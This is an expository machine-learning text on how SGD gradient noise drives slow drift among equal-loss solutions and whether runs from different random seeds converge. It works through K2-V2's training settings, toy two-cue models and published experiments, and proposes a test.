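### Slow time in a documented run

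*K2-V2* gives enough detail to calculate how much drift a large run could produce. The run's learning rate followed a cosine curve down to 1% of its peak and then stayed there. The table also includes a pilot model from the same project, whose learning rate followed a cosine curve to zero. The calculation ignores warmup, the short initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak.

| | K2-V2 | Pilot |
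|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 257 million |
| Tokens | 12.25 trillion | 41.5 billion |
| Peak learning rate η | 0.00015 | 0.00188 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.05 | 0.137 |
| Steps | 1.25 million | 46,000 |
| Fast time | 94 | 43 |
| Slow time | 0.0105 | 0.061 |
| 1/η² | 44 million steps | 283,000 steps |
| Weight-decay time, 1/(ηλ) | 133,000 steps | 3,900 steps |
| Weight-decay time as a share of the run | 10.7% | 8.4% |

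K2-V2's training ended long before the drift could matter, according to the 1/η² estimate. At a peak learning rate of 0.0001, which is also realistic for a large model, the estimate would be 100 million steps. But measured against the weight-decay timescale, the run was long enough for substantial movement.

The 1/η² estimate of the number of steps is too high because it assumes weights of about size 1. Adam's steps don't shrink with the weights, so the same step changes a small weight by a larger fraction. In the two-weight model, Adam lowers v² by about η² per step, so bringing v from 0.75 to zero at K2-V2's peak learning rate takes 25 million steps. If we scale down both weights so that v starts at 0.039, it takes 67,000 steps.

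A typical weight of 0.039 is about what K2-V2's settings imply. When gradients are mostly noise, each Adam step adds about η² to a weight's mean square, and weight decay removes 2ηλ times that mean square. The two balance at

mean square = η/(2λ) = 0.0015

which gives a typical size of 0.039. Relative to weights of this size, K2-V2's slow time is 0.0105/0.0015, or about 7. The drift timescale becomes 1/(2ηλ) steps, half the weight-decay time. This is a rough estimate for AdamW, which the equilibrium proof for normalized networks does not cover, and individual layers can have larger or smaller weights.

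Two sets of experiments support measuring the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. Li and colleagues found that runs with equal ηλ matched across a 16-fold range of learning rates at ηλ = 0.0001, even though 100 billion tokens amounted to anywhere from 0.011 to 2.9 slow times. At the larger batch size of 8,192 sequences, 100 billion tokens took only 12,500 steps, and the curves still depended on the learning rate alone. With ηλ = 0.0001, those steps cover 1.25 weight-decay times, compared with 19 at the smaller batch size, so the weights probably had too little time to reach their balanced size.

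Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, controlled the size of the weights directly. They gave runs different learning rates and weight sizes but matched the ratio between the two at every step. Over 26 comparisons, the median difference in loss was 0.0025, whereas changing only the seed in one representative setup produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016. The losses matched much less closely without certain normalization features. Both sets of experiments measured loss, so they support this measure of step size but don't show how far the weights drift among solutions of similar loss.

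The K2 team tuned the weight-decay time for validation loss on small models trained with 20 tokens per weight. They then assumed that the best weight-decay time, as a fraction of the run, falls as one over the square root of tokens per weight. K2-V2's target of 10.7% at 175 tokens per weight corresponds to about 32% at 20. A run tuned this way therefore lasts about three weight-decay times at 20 tokens per weight and nine at 175, if the learning rate stays at its peak.

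Cosine decay halves the second figure to about 4.7 weight-decay times. The last 53% of K2-V2's steps contribute only one of these. The team noticed that the loss and the size of the weights stopped changing when the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so they held the rate at that level. It is not known whether 4.7 weight-decay times are enough to finish the selection. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with normalization and weight decay, test accuracy still depended on training length after many more weight-decay times than that.

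With the same correction, noise could have moved many weights in the GPT-2 experiment by more than their initial size before the switch to larger batches, even though the slow time for that period was only 0.001. Where nothing pulls the weights back, 2,880 random steps of 0.0006 add up to a typical movement of about 0.03 per weight, and GPT-2's weights usually start at a typical size of 0.02. Yet the model's predictions soon differed from those of a low-noise run only about as much as a change of seed would cause.

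## Whether different seeds end at the same solution

The GPT-2 experiment used the difference between two seeds as its yardstick for the effect of noise. If the drift leads every run to the same flat solution, that difference should shrink the longer the runs train at a constant noise level. Researchers have proved this for a few simple models, but for ordinary networks the evidence is indirect, and most of it shows seeds staying different.

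### Four reasons why seeds stay different

Training may end before the drift is complete. With label noise at η = 0.01, seeds A and B in the two-weight model still differ widely in sharpness after 10,000 steps but are almost equally flat after 40,000.

The noise may also die out, as it does once a network fits clean labels exactly. More steps then don't move the network, but adding label noise would restart the drift.

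If the available solutions are equally sharp, label noise does not favor any of them, so more steps or more noise will not bring runs with different seeds to the same solution.

Finally, the runs may lie in separate valleys. A run that starts at u = −0.75 and v = 1.25 mirrors seed A and drifts to u = −1, while seed A drifts to u = 1. Each SGD step multiplies u by 1 − 2ηe, where e is the residual, so at η = 0.01 the sign of u can change only if e exceeds 50. These two solutions make the same predictions because the output depends on u², but in a larger network, solutions in separate valleys can compute different functions.

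### Two cues that always occur together

Ties in sharpness matter because training data often contain features that always appear together. Suppose every training photograph of a boat also shows water. A classifier can rely on the boat, the water or any mixture and still fit the data. The two-input model with squared weights, used earlier to show how the data control the speed of the drift, represents this choice. The worked example below is not a published finding.

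The output is z₁u₁² + z₂u₂², where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of the two cues in the input and u₁² and u₂² are their coefficients. In every training example, z₁ = 1, z₂ = a and the target is 1, so any weights with u₁² + au₂² = 1 fit the training data perfectly. These solutions give different outputs only when the ratio of the two cues differs from the ratio in training. For example, if a new input contains only cue 1, with z₁ = 1, the output is u₁².

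With residual e, one SGD step gives

new u₁ = (1 − 2ηe) u₁
new u₂ = (1 − 2ηae) u₂

If a = 1, both weights shrink or grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. A run whose coefficients start in the ratio 80:20 keeps that ratio, with or without label noise.

If a is slightly above 1, label noise shifts the ratio towards cue 1, because the solution that uses only this weaker input is the flattest. To find the speed, expand the change in ln(u₁²/u₂²) over one step to second order in η:

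4η(a − 1)e + 4η²(a² − 1)e²

The mean of e² is about δ². The mean of e is slightly negative, because repeated random rescaling shrinks the weights a little and the gradient has to push them back. When cue 1 supplies nearly all the output, the mean of e is −ηδ². When cue 2 does, it is −aηδ². Substituting these values gives a shift per step between

4(a − 1)δ²η² and 4a(a − 1)δ²η²

With a = 1.1, δ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the ratio of coefficients takes roughly 270,000 to 295,000 steps to go from 50:50 to 95:5. The table follows two runs that have just fitted the data and shows their outputs for an input that contains only cue 1.

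| Steps | a = 1, run C | a = 1, run D | a = 1.1, run C | a = 1.1, run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The same shift is slowest near a tie, taking about 2.9 million steps at a = 1.01. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues assume there are no exact ties, so in their model moderate label noise selects the same set of nonzero coefficients from every start in which no weight is zero.

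The flatter solution may not be the intended one. If cue 1 is the water and cue 2 is the boat, label noise leads the model to ignore the boat. Rescaling the inputs to make cue 2 slightly weaker than cue 1 would reverse this preference, even though the photographs would contain the same information.

The initial fit can also favor a different cue than the later drift does. If a = 2 and both weights start at 0.01, the weight on cue 2, the stronger cue, grows faster, and cue 2 supplies about 99% of the output by the end of the fit. With the same η and δ as before, label noise then takes between 36,000 and 72,000 steps to bring the coefficients to 95:5 in favor of cue 1. A run that stopped soon after fitting the data would therefore still rely on cue 2.

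Adam changes the result for an exact tie. Under label noise, it lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which in this model is 2(|u₁| + |u₂|). With a = 1, that sum is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, so each run drifts towards whichever cue had the larger coefficient at the start. Run C goes from 0.80 to 1 and run D from 0.20 to 0, so more training would make these two seeds disagree completely. The drift takes about 400,000 steps at η = 0.001, provided that Adam's running mean of squared gradients changes slowly compared with the fluctuations across the valley.

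### Where theory predicts a shared end point

Some changes to the weights, such as doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, never alter a network's output. For each continuous symmetry of this kind, gradient flow conserves a quantity, so the final weights still depend partly on the seed. In the two-weight model, that quantity is proportional to q.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that gradient noise generally removes this trace. They proved that, for a large class of such symmetries, each symmetry direction has a single point where the noise balances, although that point can lie at infinity. SGD moves towards it from either side. For the ReLU neuron without weight decay, the balance point is where the gradient noise has the same total variance in the incoming weights as in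 the outgoing weights.

Their experiments support this. In a small matrix-factorization problem, two standard initializations gave different starting sharpness, but SGD brought both to the same value. In linear networks with several layers, trained on MNIST, the middle layers' weight matrices ended up equal in size whether or not they started that way. In another test, a two-layer linear network was trained from the same initial weights with SGD and with noiseless gradient descent, and the two runs ended more than an order of magnitude apart.

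The result has two limits. When the network fits its training data exactly, the weights can stop before they reach the balance point, though Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models. Moving along one of these symmetries also never changes a prediction, so noise can remove the seed's influence on how a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are scaled while networks trained from different seeds still make different predictions on new inputs.

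*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) proved that, in its approximation of SGD, only symmetries that preserve the length of the weight vector can survive the noise. The surviving symmetries include discrete ones, such as swapping two neurons, and possibly rotations. The exact tie between two cues is a rotation symmetry, because turning the point (u₁, u₂) about the origin leaves u₁² + u₂² unchanged. But this symmetry holds only on the training inputs, so the seeds still make different predictions on other inputs. The paper also states that an optimizer with a separate step size for each weight, such as Adam, would break rotation symmetries too, which fits Adam's behavior in the two-cue example.

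In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) proved a related theorem about the features inside a network. Their networks have several trainable linear layers between fixed matrices and are trained with label noise. In their approximation, SGD noise lowers the mean squared gradient, so they looked for the lowest-loss solutions where this quantity is smallest. In any two such solutions, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. This holds even if the networks have different depths and widths and start from different weights.

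Most solutions with the lowest loss do not have this property. Inserting an invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next distorts the features in between without changing the output. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) also reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks, trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST images, became aligned in every pair of layers.

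This is the strongest theoretical result in favor of a shared end point, but it doesn't give the time needed to reach it. It also requires the residual to be independent of the input, and text breaks this condition because the next word is harder to predict in some contexts than in others. The data already determine the function that these linear networks compute, so the theorem shows that noise can align their features, but not that it can make networks give the same outputs on new inputs where they would otherwise differ.

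### Tiny changes that lead to different minima

Noise can bring two runs together along a manifold only if both runs reach that manifold. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how easily runs separate. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it at some point during training and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same batches with the same random image distortions, so the small weight change was the only difference between them.

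To compare the final networks, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A rise in loss along the line is called a barrier. Runs lasted 25,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of steps and then fell linearly.

At the start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights produced a large barrier, and even changing a single weight was enough to do so. The same changes made after 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps, produced much smaller barriers. By halfway, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights affected the barrier.

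With this schedule, the first 125 steps make up about 0.03% of the run's slow time. The strongest sensitivity to the seed therefore fades long before the drift can have moved the network far. Wider, shallower networks and a longer warmup reduced the sensitivity, but using both did not remove it at the start of training.

Kwok and colleagues also reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but this did not reduce the barriers. When the barriers were large, the copies had different internal features. This suggests real differences between the functions, though a better matching method might still remove some of the barriers.

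*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (Benzing, Schug and colleagues, 2022) reports more agreement in fully connected networks. After their neurons were suitably reordered, separately trained networks lay in the same valley, and so did their starting weights. However, SGD seemed to find more diverse solutions at large learning rates. Whether networks trained from different seeds end in the same valley appears to depend on the architecture and the training settings.

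Starting from a pretrained model usually makes runs more stable, but not always. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on two language-understanding tasks, the checkpoint that had been pretrained longest gave the largest barriers.

Two solutions can lie on the same manifold even when there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Seeds A and B in the two-weight model end on the same curve, at (1.25, 0.75) and (2.6, 2.4). Halfway along the straight line between them, the output is 1.225 and the loss is about 0.025, but the weights could move from one to the other along the curve at zero loss. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that curved paths may connect most or all minima. Their results show that small early changes have large and lasting effects, but not whether a slow drift could later undo some of those effects.

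### When runs stop jumping between valleys

In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when a run stops moving between valleys. They trained small networks on MNIST with SGD and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they continued training with full-batch gradient descent, so the weights settled in the valley they occupied at that checkpoint.

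The end points were compared by the test images each network got wrong. The similarity of two networks is the number of images that both misclassify divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. If two networks each make 200 errors and share 150 of them, their similarity is 150/250, or 0.6.

The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint after which the similarity between all the end points exceeds a high threshold. In most settings, freezing had happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Later checkpoints led to flatter solutions with lower test loss until freezing, after which the end points changed much less.

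Yang and colleagues measured the effect of noise by varying the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500. They made 20 runs for each setting, all from the same initial weights. The fast time at freezing, which is the freezing time multiplied by η, increased with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Stronger noise thus kept the runs mobile for longer in fast time, but not necessarily for more steps, because a higher learning rate covers the same fast time in fewer steps.

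Stronger noise also spread the end points more widely. Yang and colleagues measured this spread, for each setting, as the typical distance of the final weights from their average over the runs. The runs reached flatter solutions on average but did not converge on a single one. Some of the extra spread could come from movement within a valley or from the size of the weights, which keeps growing under cross-entropy loss.

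These experiments show that noise can favor flat solutions and still increase the differences between runs. They concern jumps between valleys rather than slow drift along one manifold. Because every run started from the same weights, they also do not show whether runs that start from different weights become more alike.

In a simple model with two valleys, stronger gradient noise makes training more likely to end in the flatter one. As training proceeds, the barrier between the valleys rises and both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise. Jumps between the valleys therefore become rarer and eventually stop. At any fixed stage, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. But it also lets jumps continue to a later stage, when the preference is stronger, and this second effect is larger.

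In this model, the odds that a run ends in the flatter valley grow as the noise strength to the power (γ − 1)/2, where γ is the steepness of the steeper valley divided by that of the flatter one. If one valley is a quarter as steep as the other, quadrupling the noise multiplies the odds by eight. The formula is approximate and applies only over a limited range of noise. Within that range, some runs still end in the steeper valley, and training them longer after they freeze does not move them.

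### Do seeds come together in longer runs?

The closest thing to a direct test is *On the Convergence of SGD Training of Neural Networks* (Breuel, 2015). Breuel trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on MNIST. Reordering a network's hidden neurons can change its weights without changing its outputs, so Breuel compared the networks by their outputs on 1,000 test images. The outputs of 100 networks generally moved closer together over 20 epochs.

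Breuel then trained two networks for 500 epochs at a very high learning rate of 5. Their training error fell to about 0.15%, but their outputs remained far apart compared with the size of the updates. Each network's outputs still depended on its initial weights, even though the two had very similar error rates.

This is evidence against fast convergence, but it does not test convergence under constant noise. The labels were clean, so the gradient noise must have weakened as the networks fitted more of the data. The test images resembled the training images, so the networks may disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks are too few to estimate how fast networks trained from different seeds approach each other.

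Breuel suggested that training consists of many nearly independent tasks that progress at very different speeds. Telling the digit 4 from 9, for example, has little to do with telling 0 from 8. In a simulation with 1,000 weights, each step picked one weight and multiplied it by 0.9, choosing the i-th weight with probability proportional to 1/i. A weight needs 44 such updates to shrink by a factor of 100, which takes on average about 330 steps for the first weight and about 330,000 for the last.

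The simulated runs all head for the same point, but they stay visibly separate for a very long time. Slow directions cause the same difficulty for drift along a manifold. A lasting difference between seeds can therefore come from unfinished ordinary learning as well as from a manifold of equal-loss solutions.

Accuracy gives weaker evidence. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 500 seeds, and the spread in accuracy did not shrink once training converged. If all the runs had reached the same function, they would have had the same accuracy on the same images, so the runs must still have made different predictions.

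*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) may seem to conflict with this. It trained 60,000 networks for each of four training lengths, up to 64 epochs, and compared their accuracy on two separate parts of the test data. After long training, seeds that did unusually well on one part were hardly more likely than the rest to do well on the other, so the seeds were almost equally good on average.

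But equally accurate networks can still make different errors. On 10,000 test images, two classifiers that are 94% accurate could misclassify the same 600 images or two sets of 600 with no overlap. So longer training can make networks trained from different seeds nearly equal in accuracy without making them agree on individual images.

*How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) compares normal training with a method that applies the same batches in reverse order, with the newest batch first and the oldest last. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each reversed run settled towards a point, but the points differed between seeds. The points can differ even if training has erased every effect of the initial weights, because the last updates in a reversed run always come from the same few batches, and those batches differ between seeds.

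*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) directly measured how much the predictions of language models trained with different seeds differ. It compared five seeds of each of several Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, at checkpoints up to step 128,000. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ.

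The models did not simply become more alike:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant; every model gives all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply as the models learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply as they begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest |

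The loss fell throughout, even while the seeds moved apart, so all the models were getting closer to the true distribution of text, but in different ways. By the end, the smallest models were about as far apart as at initialization. On rare tokens, the seeds ended further apart than they started. They agreed much better on common tokens and on function words such as "the".

The slow approach after step 2,000 could be a drift towards a common solution. Ordinary learning could also produce it, because models that approach the same true distribution must eventually approach one another. Ordinary learning would also explain why larger models, which fit text better, come together faster. The experiment did not separate the two effects, and the learning rate changed during training. The experiment covered 4,662 tokens of ordinary text, so it does not show how the models would differ on unfamiliar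 input.

### An experiment that would test it

A literature search found no experiment that trains networks from different seeds for longer and longer at constant noise and compares their predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This test would be feasible with a small image classifier.

The training images could contain two cues that always occur together, such as an object's shape and a colored border. The test images would separate the cues by pairing each shape with the wrong border. Twenty networks with different seeds would first fit the training data, then continue training at a constant learning rate, with random label flips at every step to keep the noise from dying out. At intervals, a copy of each network would train briefly on the full data set without noise before the networks are compared, so that fluctuations across the valley would not affect the result.

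Two runs with different initial weights can be compared with two runs that start from the same weights but see the data in a different order. If the runs with different starts end no further apart than the runs with a common start, the initial weights no longer matter. Requiring exact agreement would be too strict, because diffusion would keep the runs slightly apart even then. The runs with a common start would need to be long enough to separate fully, or this comparison would also be too strict.

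Comparing runs at different learning rates can distinguish drift from ordinary learning. For example, 50,000 steps at η = 0.1 and 200,000 steps at η = 0.05 both have a slow time of 500, but their fast times are 5,000 and 10,000. If drift brings the seeds together, they should be about equally close to each other at both rates. If ordinary learning brings them together, they should be closer at the lower rate. Local SGD strengthens the drift without strengthening diffusion, so it could show in a shorter run what much longer training would do.

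The same runs would help to separate the four reasons for lasting differences, especially if some networks also continued with clean labels.

| Result | Most likely reason for the original difference |
|---|---|
| Seeds keep getting closer under the original noise | The drift had run out of time |
| Seeds stay apart with clean labels but come together with label noise | The noise had died out |
| Seeds stay apart with label noise, with equal sharpness and a low-loss path between them | The solutions are tied |
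| Seeds stay apart with label noise, and no low-loss path turns up | The runs are in separate valleys |

The last two rows would need a search for curved paths, since the loss can rise along a straight line between two solutions on the same manifold. Failing to find a path would not prove that none exists. Near-ties would be the hardest to identify, because in a run of 500,000 steps, seeds that would approach each other over ten million steps look the same as seeds that never would. Varying the strength of one cue would help, because in the two-cue model doubling a small difference in strength halves the time needed, while an exact tie never resolves under SGD.
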